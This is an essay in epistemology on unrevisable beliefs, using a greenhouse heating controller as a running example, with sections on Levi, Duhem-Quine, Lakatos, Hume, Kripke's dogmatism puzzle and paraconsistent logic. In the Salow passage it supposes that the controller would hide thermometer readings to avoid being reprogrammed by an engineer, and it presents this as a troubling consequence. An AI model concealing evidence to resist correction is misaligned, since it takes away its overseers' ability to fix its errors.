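# Unrevisable Beliefs and Conflicting Evidence: Coherence, Error and Action

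## What it means to hold a belief as unrevisable

An unrevisable belief is one that its holder will not give up, whatever they observe. Philosophers also call such a belief incorrigible. Most beliefs can be revised. Someone who thinks a shop is open, for example, stops thinking so when they find the door locked. If their belief were unrevisable, they would have to explain the locked door another way, such as a jammed lock or the wrong door, and find another explanation at the next sign that the shop was shut. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, has long asked whether any belief should be held this way. Unrevisable beliefs also matter to logicians, statisticians, engineers, psychologists and, more recently, people who test AI systems.

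### The greenhouse controller

A program that controls the heating of a greenhouse holds as fixed that the air inside never falls below 10 °C. One night its thermometer reads 4 °C. The program is a very simple agent, and it believes a statement only in the sense that it stores the statement, draws conclusions from it and acts on them.

Three statements now collide:

- The air never falls below 10 °C. This is the core belief, the one the agent will not give up whatever it observes.
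- The thermometer works. This is an auxiliary belief: it links the core belief to observations.
- The thermometer reads 4. This is the input, meaning what reaches the agent.

The thermometer is the source, meaning whatever delivers an input, such as an instrument, a witness or a web page. An input is distinct from any conclusion about the world drawn from it. The controller receives a figure on a display and can conclude that the air is at 4 °C only with the help of the auxiliary belief.

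Any two of the three statements rule out the remaining one. If the thermometer works and reads 4, the air is at 4 °C and the core belief is false. If the air never falls below 10 °C and the thermometer works, the display cannot be showing 4, so the controller must have misread it. If the air never falls below 10 °C and the display does show 4, the thermometer is faulty. A controller that could revise anything would have three ways out. With the core fixed it has two: blame the thermometer, or doubt that it read the display correctly. (The blame can also land in more places than this suggests, because "the thermometer works" is shorthand for a good deal: the sensor hangs in the air and not against cold glass, the wiring is sound, the scale is Celsius.)

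A controller that attributes the reading to a faulty thermometer does so without anyone having inspected the instrument. Its conclusion is based entirely on the core belief and the reading, so it is only as reliable as the core belief. But an unrevisable belief can be true, and if the temperature really cannot fall below 10 °C, this is a sound way to detect a fault and takes little effort.

Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, pioneered the formal study of belief change. In his account, as described in *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology* (Tamminga, 2003), an agent adopts in advance a "program" for turning a stimulus into a statement, such as looking at a display and believing the figure shown. Agents follow such programs when they make observations or consult witnesses or experts. The agent trusts the program without thinking it perfect, so even a correctly followed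 program can produce a statement that contradicts what the agent already believes. Levi allows three responses to this conflict. The agent can stop trusting the program and return to its old beliefs, drop the old belief and accept the new statement, or suspend judgement on both.

Two of these options are unavailable to the greenhouse controller. It cannot give up its belief in the floor, and it cannot suspend judgement, since that would also mean ceasing to believe in the floor. A person who finds that the forecast conflicts with the view from the window can wait and see, but the controller's belief about the air temperature was fixed before the reading arrived.

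### Certain, costly to lose, or permanent

Levi distinguished being certain of a belief from holding it as unrevisable. As Hansson (2010) explains Levi's terms in *Infallibility and Incorrigibility*, to treat a belief as infallible is to give it maximum certainty now, so that nothing inconsistent with it counts as a serious possibility. To treat it as incorrigible is to claim that one will never change one's mind about it, whatever evidence turns up. Levi thought people were entitled to treat many ordinary beliefs about the world as infallible, but not as incorrigible.

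A statement is a "serious possibility" for an agent if it is consistent with everything the agent now fully believes. Boyd, in *Levi's Challenge and Peirce's Theory/Practice Distinction*, repeats Levi's example of a tossed coin that flies off towards Alpha Centauri. Logic permits this, but what we know about coins rules it out. Full belief is stronger than a probability of 1. Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, considers a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The probability that the game stops after finitely many tosses is 1. A player can accept this and still regard an endless run of tails as possible, while a player who fully believes that the game will stop has ruled that out.

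An agent that rules out error in a belief can still expect to change its mind, because being certain now does not prevent revision later. *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Olsson 2006) gives the example of the American leaders who invaded Iraq. Before the invasion, they were presumably certain that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, and so saw no point in further inspections. Afterwards, they apparently came to believe that he had none.

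One argument holds that people should never give up a belief they are certain of. Suppose the aim of inquiry is to find the complete true account of the world. Someone certain of a belief is certain that it belongs in that account. As they see it, giving the belief up can only lead away from the goal, and they might never get it back. On this reasoning, inquirers only ever add beliefs. According to Olsson, Levi replied by changing the aim. An inquirer should try to avoid error only at the next step, as judged by present beliefs, and may sensibly give up a certainty now to reach a more informative set of beliefs later.

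As Tamminga points out, the reply has the odd consequence that an agent giving up a full belief is giving up something it regards as definitely true. It therefore needs a strong reason, and Levi recognised only two: a contradiction has already arisen, as in the greenhouse, or a rival theory explains enough puzzling results to deserve an unprejudiced hearing. A review of *Knowledge and Inquiry*, a collection of essays on his work, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Levi's view that current beliefs need no justification does not explain why people gather evidence to test beliefs they already hold. The objection seems fair, since a controller that was certain of its floor, even revisably, would have no obvious reason to install a second thermometer.

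A belief can also be permanent without being certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) describes a mother who cannot give up the belief that her son did not commit a murder, even though doubt torments her. The greenhouse controller's belief is both certain and permanent, since it rules out cold air now and will still rule it out after any reading.

Other beliefs can be revised, but only on strong evidence. W. V. Quine's picture of belief as a web, in which some statements are given up more readily than others, is the best-known version of this idea. Suppose a second controller ranks the floor far above its trust in any single thermometer. On the first night it does what the first controller does, reading 4 and storing "faulty". But if five thermometers of different makes all read 4 and there is ice on the water tank, it gives up the floor. An observer can't tell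 the two controllers apart from a single refusal, and may not be able to after ten, because they differ in whether any evidence would be enough to make them give it up.

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that people can be capable of revising a belief even when strong emotion or inattention keeps them from doing so, just as a glass wrapped in thick padding is still breakable though it does not break when struck. She also argues that a state which cannot respond to strong contrary evidence is not a belief, and may be an assumption or a pretence. Rationality requires people to revise their beliefs when they meet such evidence, she reasons, and nobody can be required to do what they cannot do. If she is right, "core belief" is a misnomer and the controller has a built-in assumption. That would matter for the theory of belief, but it does not help the controller, because an assumption that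 it reasons from and acts on clashes with the reading just as a belief would.

Levi himself allowed for some permanent commitments. His term for the sentences an agent will not give up under any circumstances was the urcorpus. In the passages that Boyd quotes, it consists of the truths of logic, set theory and mathematics. Tamminga adds the agent's conception of what counts as an error, since the agent needs that to judge any proposed change. The controller's minimum temperature is an ordinary claim about the world, which a cold night could falsify, but the controller treats it as unrevisable, like a truth of arithmetic.

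### Refusing a reading, or keeping it and denying what it shows

The controller can respond to the reading of 4 in two ways, which leave it with different beliefs about the thermometer. If it decides that it misread the display, it discards the 4, goes on trusting the thermometer, and takes the next reading at face value. If it accepts that the display showed 4, it can conclude that the thermometer is faulty. This second response is called explaining away, which means attributing an unwelcome input to a cause that leaves the core belief untouched. If the display then shows 15 tomorrow, the reading will fit the core belief but come from a thermometer that the controller has already judged faulty.

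An agent can also accept only part of an input. Tamminga quotes an example from the logicians Eduardo Fermé and Sven Ove Hansson, in which a child reports that a dinosaur has broken his grandmother's vase. The parent probably believes that the vase is broken but rejects the claim that a dinosaur broke it. The controller could likewise accept one part of the message "vent open, air at 4 °C" and reject the other.

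Evidence can conflict with a belief in two ways, as Helton notes. Suppose you think you see a bison in the distance. Reliable testimony that there are no bison in the area counts against the belief directly. News that your eyesight is badly malfunctioning undermines the belief by removing your ground for it, without bearing on whether a bison is there. Explaining away answers direct evidence with an undermining claim, as when the thermometer shows that the air is cold and the controller concludes that the thermometer is broken. People can legitimately do this whenever they have separate grounds for the claim, such as a frayed wire, but the controller suspects the thermometer only because the reading contradicts its core belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that a certainty which nothing could defeat would let its holder reject any counterevidence as misleading, but the reading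 puts in question whether the floor of 10 °C is such a certainty.

### Three senses of coherence

Whether the controller's beliefs "cohere" depends on the sense of the word, and there are at least three in use.

Logical consistency is the weakest requirement. A set of beliefs is consistent if it neither contains nor implies a contradiction. Any two of the three greenhouse statements are consistent, but all three together are not.

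Degrees of belief must also meet conditions that Levi lists separately from consistency. No degree is below 0. Equivalent statements get the same degree. Whatever follows from what the agent takes as given gets 1. If two statements exclude each other, their degrees add up to the degree for "one or the other". The degree for *x* and *y* equals the degree for *y* multiplied by the degree for *x* given *y*. A controller that gave 0.7 to "the vent is open" and 0.5 to "the vent is closed" would break these rules because the total would be 1.2 instead of 1, even though its full beliefs would not be contradictory. The word "coherent", used without qualification, means that beliefs are consistent and that any degrees of belief follow the rules of probability.

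The third sense is mutual support. Justin and Trpin, in *Coherentist Echo Chambers*, illustrate it with two sets of statements. In one, an author is well regarded, critics praised her last book, and the book was up for a major prize. In the other, the author is well regarded, today is Thursday, and Python is a programming language. Both sets are consistent, but only the statements in the first hang together. One measure they use, due to Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all the statements are true by what that probability would be if they were independent:

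*P*(A₁ and … and Aₙ) ÷ [*P*(A₁) × … × *P*(Aₙ)]

The measure divides the probability that two statements are both true by the product of their separate probabilities. If the statements each have probability 0.5 and are unrelated, both are true with probability 0.25 and the measure is 1. If both are true with probability 0.4, the measure is 1.6. A statement with probability 1 drops out of the ratio, so a core belief held with that probability does not change the measure. In the greenhouse example, "the thermometer is faulty" and "it reads 4" support each other. Each makes the other more likely, because only a faulty thermometer would show 4 in air that never falls below 10 °C.

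### Coherent and wrong

Suppose that the air is at 4 °C and the thermometer is sound. The controller believes that the air never falls below 10 °C, that the display showed 4 and that the thermometer is faulty. These beliefs are consistent, because all three could be true in a warm greenhouse with a broken thermometer. The controller's degrees of belief can also obey the rules of probability, which constrain how the degrees fit together but leave most of their starting values open. The beliefs about the reading and the fault support each other. Yet the first and third beliefs are false. Tests of consistency, probability and mutual support don't reveal the error because they compare beliefs only with other beliefs, not with the actual air temperature.

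The philosopher Peter Klein faced a version of this problem when he tried to define certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one of his conditions is that the person has warrant for denying every statement that would weaken the belief. But false beliefs could supply that warrant, even for denying true statements. Klein therefore added that no true statement may weaken the belief. Whether that condition holds depends on the world, so an agent cannot establish it just by checking that its beliefs fit together.

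Justin and Trpin simulated what can happen when agents use mutual support as a filter for new information. Groups of ten agents tried to learn the probabilities connecting four events: clouds, rain, a running sprinkler and wet grass. All began with wrong probabilities and a source that confirmed them. The chance of drawing on that source fell by one percentage point a round, so every observation was accurate from round 100 until the simulation ended at round 300. Agents who accepted all the information they received reliably ended up with accurate beliefs. The others ignored any information that would make their picture of the world less coherent, and on average their beliefs hardly changed after round 100.

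Justin and Trpin acknowledge that the result depends on their choice to make the misleading source more coherent than the truth, and that a less coherent source might not have trapped the agents. They claim only to show how such a trap could arise, not that it explains people's persistent errors. Their agents had no unrevisable belief and would have accepted the accurate picture if it had scored at least as well, whereas a controller with a fixed core could not accept it even then.

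Suppose an agent holds as unrevisable the belief that a greenhouse is warm. When the thermometer reads cold, the agent concludes that the thermometer is broken. It holds these same three beliefs about the greenhouse, the reading and the thermometer whether the greenhouse is cold and the thermometer works, or the greenhouse is warm and the thermometer is broken. Can the agent stay coherent as evidence of cold accumulates from more thermometers, a gardener and frost on the leaves? Does it respond to each contradiction by doubting the instrument, the witness or its own reading of the display? And can it act well if it leaves the heating off in both cases?

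## Philosophical arguments for and against immunity to evidence

An agent can keep almost any belief without contradicting itself if it changes enough of its other beliefs. This does not by itself justify ignoring evidence, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Philosophers have offered several separate arguments for ignoring evidence. Some hold that inquiry requires holding some beliefs fixed, and others that a law of nature outweighs any testimony against it. One well-known puzzle starts from the idea that anyone who knows something also knows that evidence against it must be misleading.

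### Observations test beliefs in groups

The greenhouse controller can keep its belief in a minimum of 10 °C because a reading of 4 contradicts that belief only if the thermometer works. The French physicist Pierre Duhem found the same pattern throughout physics. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that physicists can never test a hypothesis by itself, since they need other theories to derive a prediction from it and still more to interpret their instruments. If *H* is the hypothesis, *A* the auxiliary beliefs and *O* the predicted observation, a failed test has this form:

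- If *H* and *A* are both true, *O* will happen.
- *O* does not happen.
- So *H* and *A* are not both true.

When a prediction fails, the error may lie in the hypothesis *H* or in another assumption used to derive the prediction. Newton, for example, thought that light consisted of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that light is slower in water. Many took this to refute the projectile theory. Duhem replied that the measurement counted only against Newton's whole system, which included assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles. He thought physicists could have built another projectile theory to fit Foucault's result if they had wanted to. In another case, Otto Wiener had apparently refuted a claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates, but Henri Poincaré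 showed that the claim survives if one changes the assumption about which kind of energy determines brightness.

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1951) extended the point to beliefs of every kind. He wrote that people can hold any statement true "come what may" if they make drastic enough changes elsewhere in their beliefs. They can keep even a belief about what is in front of them by saying they hallucinated, much as the controller can decide that it misread the display. He added that no statement is immune to revision, including the laws of logic. Philosophers call the shared idea the Duhem-Quine thesis.

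Adolf Grünbaum objected in 1962 that logic guarantees less than Quine suggested. Dropping *A* removes the contradiction, but explaining the surprising observation requires a replacement for *A* that implies it when combined with *H*, and there may be none. Someone can always keep saying that ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic by using "ordinary buttermilk" to mean arsenic, but then they are no longer talking about buttermilk. Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, reports that Quine conceded in a letter that the thesis, as he had used it, was "probably trivial". The controller can easily replace *A* for one reading, since a thermometer that reads at least six degrees low would show 4 in air that is warm enough. Replacing *A* is harder with five thermometers of different makes, because the replacement must explain why they all err in the same direction.

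Elliott Sober raised a different objection. A woman who takes a pregnancy test must assume that the test is reliable to learn anything from the result. She may reasonably suspect a one-off false result, but the result alone gives her no reason to change her view of how reliable such tests are. To test their reliability, she would need a different experiment, such as trying the test on people whose condition she already knows. Verhaegh answers on Quine's behalf that Sober is describing what is reasonable, while Quine was describing only what logic permits. This seems right, but it means the thesis is of little use to the controller, which still needs separate grounds for suspecting its thermometer.

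Duhem thought that such reasons exist but are too vague to write down as rules, and he called them "good sense". Jean-Baptiste Biot defended Newton's projectile theory of light for years by adding one correction after another, and gave up after Foucault's measurement. He could have continued without contradicting himself, but Duhem thought that doing so would have shown a lack of good sense. Duhem also warned against assuming that any principle is permanently safe. For thousands of years people believed that light travels in straight lines, and carpenters and surveyors relied on this to check whether things were straight. Physicists attributed the bending of light around obstacles to experimental error until they tired of this and rebuilt optics without the principle.

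### Lakatos and the price of protecting a theory

Biot and his opponents could both claim good sense. The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a test that outsiders could apply. He thought scientists work in research programmes, each with a "hard core" of laws and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* describes the core as inviolable and the belt as open to revision. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) called the rule that protects the core the "negative heuristic". Scientists who follow this rule change the belt when a prediction fails.

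Lakatos accepted that scientists may protect a theory from conflicting evidence, because new theories nearly always face awkward results and scientists who dropped a theory at the first of them would never develop one. He judged a research programme by what the protective changes achieve. A programme makes theoretical progress if the changes lead to new predictions, and empirical progress if some of those predictions come true. For example, astronomers protected Newton's law of gravity by attributing the odd path of Uranus to an unseen planet, and they found Neptune. A programme degenerates if its supporters only account for awkward facts after the event. Lakatos's standard example was Marxism, whose defenders, he thought, explained each prediction's failure only after it had happened.

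The test also applies to the greenhouse controller. If the controller explains the 4 by concluding that the sensor is resting against cold glass, this implies that moving the sensor will raise the reading. If it does, the explanation gains some support. If the reading stays at 4 and the controller next blames the wiring, then the power supply, then the replacement thermometer, its programme is degenerating. A controller with an unrevisable belief could recognise this, but it could not respond as Lakatos intended, by abandoning the programme. His scientists choose to protect the hard core while they pursue a programme, and they can leave for a better one, so the hard core is not an unrevisable belief.

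Lakatos did not say when scientists must abandon a degenerating programme. Such programmes sometimes recover, so he allowed scientists to stay with one as long as they admitted its poor record. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit never forbids anything. Lakatos's standard does seem weak as advice to an individual scientist. It is more useful to someone outside the programme, such as a funder or a greenhouse owner, who can compare records and decide when to stop paying for it.

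### Beliefs that doubt depends on

Ludwig Wittgenstein offered a reason for exempting some beliefs from doubt. In *On Certainty*, notes from the last eighteen months of his life, he discussed the philosopher G. E. Moore, who claimed to know, for example, that he had two hands and that the earth had existed long before his birth. Wittgenstein thought "know" was the wrong word, because a person who knows something can usually give grounds for it, and Moore had no grounds surer than the claims themselves. He compared such claims to the hinges of a door, which must stay put for the door to turn. A historian who doubts the date of a battle takes for granted that the earth existed at the time. If she doubted that too, no document could help her settle the date.

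Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a hinge is. Danièle Moyal-Sharrock has defended a reading on which hinges are certainties that people show in how they act. On this reading, someone who stands up without checking that they have feet has not judged that they have feet, and so holds no judgement that evidence could contradict. Others take a hinge to be fixed only for a particular inquiry, so a geologist might investigate what a historian takes for granted. Wittgenstein gave this second reading some support when he compared hinges to a riverbed, which guides the water but can shift over time. Crispin Wright developed a further view, on which people can have a rational warrant to trust some propositions without having evidence for them. He calls this warrant an entitlement in *The Perils of Dogmatism* (Wright, 2007).

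An obvious worry is that anyone could defend a dogma by calling it a hinge. Members of a sect might say that all their questions presuppose their founder's infallibility. Wittgenstein's notes do little to rule this out. He imagined people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist, and thought that anyone arguing with them would run out of arguments and turn to persuasion.

One answer is to ask what inquiry would remain if the supposed hinge were given up. A controller that doubted whether it could read displays at all could not measure anything, but if it gave up its belief in the 10 °C minimum, it could still measure the temperature, and more accurately, so that belief is not a hinge. This answer works less well against the sect, because an inquiry into what the founder meant people to do would collapse without the founder's authority. Wright's version has a stronger safeguard, which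 he set out in an earlier paper: a person is entitled to a proposition only if they have no sufficient reason to think it false. Such an entitlement lets people start without supporting evidence, but they can lose it when enough contrary evidence turns up.

Helton argues in *The Revisability View of Belief* that a state which cannot respond to strong contrary evidence is not a belief. Her test is whether the state could change while its holder's psychological mechanisms stay as they are, and she applies it to octopuses, machines and extraterrestrials as well as people. The change must also be a rational response to the evidence. She imagines someone who reads that the government has captured an extraterrestrial, falls off a chair in shock, and hits their head, which makes them lose the belief that there are no extraterrestrials. This is not rational revision. By the same standard, wiping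 the controller's memory would not show that the controller could revise anything.

Helton's account leaves room for some hinges. If evidence never conflicts with an obvious necessary truth, a belief in that truth passes her test trivially. A certainty that evidence could contradict, but that its holder could never give up, fails the test and so counts as some state other than belief. Moyal-Sharrock says something close to this about hinges in general. Helton's account is also compatible with Quine's view. He claimed only that people can keep any statement without violating logic, and made no claim about whether they are psychologically able to give it up.

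The weakest step in Helton's argument is probably the principle that people can be required to revise a belief only if they are able to. Debtors still owe money that they cannot repay. A critic could likewise say that a man with a fixed delusion still believes it and ought to give it up, even though he cannot. The objection depends on whether requirements of reason are like debts, which bind people who cannot meet them, or like instructions, which are meant for people who can follow them. Examples alone seem unlikely to decide that.

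### When witnesses contradict a law of nature

In his 1748 essay on miracles, David Hume held that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence. Uniform experience provides an enormous amount of evidence for a law of nature, whereas the evidence for a miracle is usually someone's word. A listener should therefore ask whether it is more likely that the law failed or that the witness is lying or mistaken. Hume's rule was to accept the testimony only if its falsehood would be a greater miracle than the event it describes.

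Hume's rule for rejecting reports of miracles requires weighing the testimony against the improbability of the event each time, and the testimony can be strong enough to accept. Hume said he would accept a report of eight days of darkness over the whole earth in January 1600 if writers in every language recorded it and travellers kept bringing back the same tradition. He was less open to reports of resurrection. If all the historians of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died, been seen dead by her physicians and court, and returned a month later to rule for three more years, he would still conclude that her death had been faked.

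Hume also discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The prince had lived only in a hot climate, and Hume thought he reasoned correctly in asking for very strong testimony, even though he was wrong about frost. Hume explained that frost did not contradict the prince's experience, because the prince had never seen what water does in a cold country. But the prince could not tell this from his own experience. A controller that has recorded only warm nights has the same limitation on the first cold one.

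The best-known reply to Hume concerns numbers of witnesses. Charles Babbage, the designer of early calculating machines, argued in 1837 that enough independent witnesses can outweigh any improbability, however large, as long as each is more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not. Let *r* be the first of those probabilities divided by the second. Then, for *n* independent witnesses who all report the event:

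odds after the reports = odds before × *r*ⁿ

Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and each witness would report it with probability 0.99 if it happened and 0.01 if it did not. The likelihood ratio *r* is then 99. One witness's report leaves the odds at about 10,000 to 1 against the event, three reports bring them to roughly even, and a fourth brings them to about 96 to 1 in favor.

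The calculation depends heavily on the witnesses being independent. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a hoaxer has arranged for every witness to tell the same story. The probability of unanimous reports of a false event can then never fall below one in a thousand, so even an unlimited number of witnesses multiplies the odds by at most 1,000. The probability of the event stays at about one in a thousand. Hume's suspicion about Elizabeth's court was of this kind, since courtiers can conspire. Five thermometers on one failing power supply can also all be wrong together, while a thermometer, a gardener and frost on the leaves are much less likely to be.

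Babbage's reply does not help with an agent that gives the event zero probability, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Hume's listener starts from a small probability above zero, so enough testimony of the right kind can persuade him.

### Kripke's puzzle about knowledge

Saul Kripke discovered an argument that seems to recommend ignoring evidence even about ordinary matters. He presented it in a lecture in 1972 and published it only in 2011. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out his original steps. Here they are for a woman who knows some statement *p*, such as that her car is in the car park:

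1. If she knows *p*, knows that *p* implies *q*, and concludes *q* on that basis, then she knows *q*.
2. If *p* is true, any evidence against *p* is misleading, in the sense that it leads to a false conclusion.
3. She knows *p*, and she knows step 2.
4. So, once she draws the conclusion, she knows that any evidence against *p* is misleading.
5. If she knows that an action will have a certain result, and wants above all to avoid that result, she should resolve now not to take the action.
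6. So she should resolve now not to let any evidence against *p* influence her.

The action in step 5 is doubting or denying *p* because of future evidence. The result she wants to avoid is losing a true belief or gaining a false one. Each earlier step looks harmless, but step 6 seems absurd. Peter Unger and others have turned the puzzle into an argument for scepticism. Baumann summarises it in *Knowledge and Dogmatism*: knowledge would permit people to ignore contrary evidence, nothing ever permits this, so nobody knows anything. Baumann rejects the first claim.

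Gilbert Harman, who brought the puzzle into print in 1973, replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose the woman's friend tells her that he saw a tow truck take a car just like hers. She may no longer know that her car is in the car park. If so, she also no longer knows that the friend's report is misleading, and has no justification for ignoring it.

This explains why she should listen once the friend has spoken. But Kripke's conclusion was about a resolution she makes beforehand, while she still has the knowledge. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, asks why she should not take a pill that would stop her changing her mind, or avoid anyone likely to disagree. One common answer is that she should allow for a small chance of being wrong. Salow thinks the puzzle can be solved even without that chance.

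His solution relies on Preservation, the principle that people may keep all of their beliefs after making a discovery consistent with everything they were entitled to believe before it. If Preservation is true, the puzzle does not arise. Suppose a football fan reads in the *Times* that Arsenal won and considers avoiding the *Guardian* in case it reports a defeat. If the fan trusts the *Times*, they also believe that the *Guardian*, a decent paper, reports a win. Any report they think might really appear would let them keep their belief that Arsenal won, so they have no reason to avoid the *Guardian*.

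However, Preservation may be false. Salow describes someone who picks up a suitcase and judges that it weighs about 15 kg. Suppose this entitles them to believe that it weighs between 12 and 18 kg. Their beliefs leave open that it weighs more than 17.5 kg. If they discovered that it did, they should stop being sure that it weighs less than 18 kg, since their estimate would have turned out to be badly off. They would then have to give up a belief because of a discovery that was consistent with their beliefs.

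Salow rejects an argument that they should refuse to find out whether the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg. According to the argument, finding out can never improve a belief that is already true and might make them lose it, so refusing is at least as good and possibly better. Salow thinks they should instead ask which option is better *if the two turn out differently*. The options differ only if the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg, and on that supposition they are no longer confident that it weighs less than 18 kg. They therefore have no reason to think that keeping the belief would be better, and the argument for refusing fails. This reply does not depend on whether Preservation is true. Salow admits that it will not convert a committed dogmatist, and that more work would be needed to show that people must always be willing to look at further evidence.

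Salow's solution assumes that a person would doubt the belief when supposing that strong contrary evidence had turned up, but an agent with an unrevisable belief would not. The greenhouse controller, for example, still believes that the air is at 10 °C or above when it supposes that every thermometer in the building reads 4 °C. If it expected an engineer to reprogram it after such readings, Salow's rule would favour hiding them, because the controller would expect the change to replace a true belief with a false one. Salow does not discuss such an agent, but the result is troubling because a rule that keeps ordinary believers open to evidence would give this one a reason to avoid it.

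*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* accepts step 6. It argues that if a person knows *p*, and cares only about keeping true beliefs and avoiding false ones, it is not irrational for them to ignore evidence against *p*. The paper distinguishes what people should do given the facts from what they should do given what they are aware of. If a cup happens to hold a cure, a gravely ill woman should, given the facts, drink from it, even if she has no idea what is in it. Similarly, someone who knows *p* should, given the facts, ignore the counter-evidence. To see that this applies to them, they would also have to know that they know *p*.

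This defence does not work for someone whose belief is false. Nobody can know a falsehood, so their argument fails at step 3. But they may feel as sure as someone who does know and repeat every step in good faith. In practice, then, people who follow the policy "ignore evidence against what you know" will ignore evidence against whatever they think they know, whether or not they are right.

### Ignoring weak evidence to save effort

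People cannot examine all the evidence they encounter, so they have good reason to dismiss some of it unexamined. Fatollahi (2022), in *Conservative Treatment of Evidence*, defends a practice he calls closing inquiry. A person who has closed inquiry into a question sets aside new evidence about it with little or no scrutiny, unless the evidence is strong enough to justify reopening the question. He argues that the effort people spend on a piece of evidence should depend partly on how much they expect it to change their beliefs. When a belief is already highly probable, most new evidence will change little. A stranger's astonishing claim about the nature of reality would change a great deal if true, but you can reasonably ignore it if you think it is unlikely enough.

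He makes a similar case for examining contrary evidence more closely than favourable evidence, since contrary evidence would usually force larger changes if it were genuine. In his view, neither practice does serious long-run harm by itself, though either can do more harm when people also forget the evidence they have set aside. A controller that dismissed a reading of 4 each night and kept no log would treat the thirtieth such reading as if it were the first. Fatollahi distinguishes closing inquiry from the dogmatism in Kripke's puzzle, where a person refuses to reopen the question however strong the evidence. An agent with an unrevisable belief is dogmatic in this sense.

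Argument alone cannot settle where to set the threshold for reopening a question. Philosophers can show that the controller may keep its belief without contradiction, and that certainty does not protect that belief as knowledge might. But they cannot work out by reasoning how often the greenhouse gets cold, how often its thermometers fail, or whether all five share a power supply. The owner needs this information to decide how many readings of 4 to ignore before checking the heating.

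## How a contradiction spreads and how logics contain it

The greenhouse controller could also keep its belief that the air never falls below 10 °C, trust the thermometer, and conclude from the display that the air is at 4 °C. In classical logic, which mathematicians ordinarily use, an agent that accepts both claims about the air can prove any statement. Logicians call this explosion. Some prevent it by weakening the rules of inference, and others by reasoning only from consistent parts of the agent's beliefs.

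### From one contradiction to every statement

Let *p* be "the air is at 10 °C or above" and *q* be "the vents are open". The proof has four lines:

1. *p*. This is the core belief applied to tonight.
2. *p* or *q*. This follows from line 1, because an "or" statement is true if either part is.
3. Not *p*. This follows from the reading of 4, taken at face value.
4. *q*. This follows from lines 2 and 3: one of the two is true, and it is not *p*.

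The controller has now "proved" that the vents are open without checking them. If *q* is "the vents are shut", the same four lines prove that too. People use each of these steps every day. The last, called disjunctive syllogism, is ordinary elimination. For example, if the keys are in the coat or the car, and they are not in the coat, then they are in the car. The problem is that the proof relies on *p* being true in line 2 and false in line 4.

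The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the argument for explosion, the principle that a contradiction entails every conclusion, to the twelfth-century logician William of Soissons. The argument is now usually named after C. I. Lewis. William's school held that an argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. Contradictory premises cannot all be true, so any conclusion follows from them on this definition. Other medieval logicians also required the meaning of the premises to contain the meaning of the conclusion, which rules out explosion. In the late fifteenth century, the Cologne School rejected the argument by giving up disjunctive syllogism.

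Even if a program never looks for such proofs, explosion makes it useless to ask what a contradictory set of data implies. In *Inconsistency-Tolerant Querying of Description Logic Knowledge Bases*, Bienvenu and Bourgaux compare two staff lists at a university where nobody can hold more than one of the posts of professor, lecturer and fellow. The first list has Sam as both professor and lecturer, and Alex as a fellow. The second has Sam as a professor, and Alex as both fellow and lecturer. Anyone reading the first list would still conclude that Alex is a fellow. But under the classical rules each list implies everything, so asking either list who holds any of the three posts returns both names.

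People work with contradictory theories without drawing absurd conclusions from them. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, electrons circled the nucleus without giving off energy, but the model also included Maxwell's equations, which imply that such electrons do give off energy. Physicists did not use this contradiction to infer whatever they liked about electrons. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes this as evidence that their reasoning did not follow classical logic, although they may just have avoided using the two conflicting parts together.

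Refusing the reading before storing it helps the controller avoid the problem only if its beliefs are already consistent. *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (Sauerwald, 2024) proves that no method can satisfy one standard set of rules for refusing information if the rules must also cover agents with contradictory beliefs.

### Logics that tolerate a contradiction

Logicians call a logic without explosion paraconsistent. Someone can use such a logic without accepting that any contradiction is true. One of the simplest is LP, the "logic of paradox", which Graham Priest published in 1979. In LP a statement can be true (*t*), false (*f*) or both (*b*), and "both" ranks below true and above false. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves "both" unchanged. "And" gives the lower of two values, and "or" gives the higher. "If *p* then *q*" means "not *p*, or *q*".

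| *p* | *q* | not *p* | *p* and *q* | *p* or *q* | if *p* then *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | *t* | *f* | *t* | *t* | *t* |
| *t* | *b* | *f* | *b* | *t* | *b* |
| *t* | *f* | *f* | *f* | *t* | *f* |
| *b* | *t* | *b* | *b* | *t* | *t* |
| *b* | *b* | *b* | *b* | *b* | *b* |
| *b* | *f* | *b* | *f* | *b* | *b* |
| *f* | *t* | *t* | *f* | *t* | *t* |
| *f* | *b* | *t* | *f* | *b* | *t* |
| *f* | *f* | *t* | *f* | *f* | *t* |

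An argument is valid in LP if its conclusion is *t* or *b* whenever all its premises are. The step from line 1 to line 2 of the explosion proof passes this test, because "*p* or *q*" is *t* or *b* whenever *p* is. The step to line 4 fails, because when *p* is *b* and *q* is *f*, the premises "*p* or *q*" and "not *p*" are both *b* but the conclusion *q* is *f*. The controller can therefore believe that the air is warm and that it is cold without concluding anything about the vents.

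The same row shows that LP also loses modus ponens, the ordinary inference from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" to *q*. Both premises are *b* there, while *q* is false. Suppose the controller stores the rule "if the air is below 10 °C, the seedlings are in danger" and accepts that the air is below 10 °C. In LP, it can conclude only that either the seedlings are in danger or "the air is below 10 °C" is both true and false.

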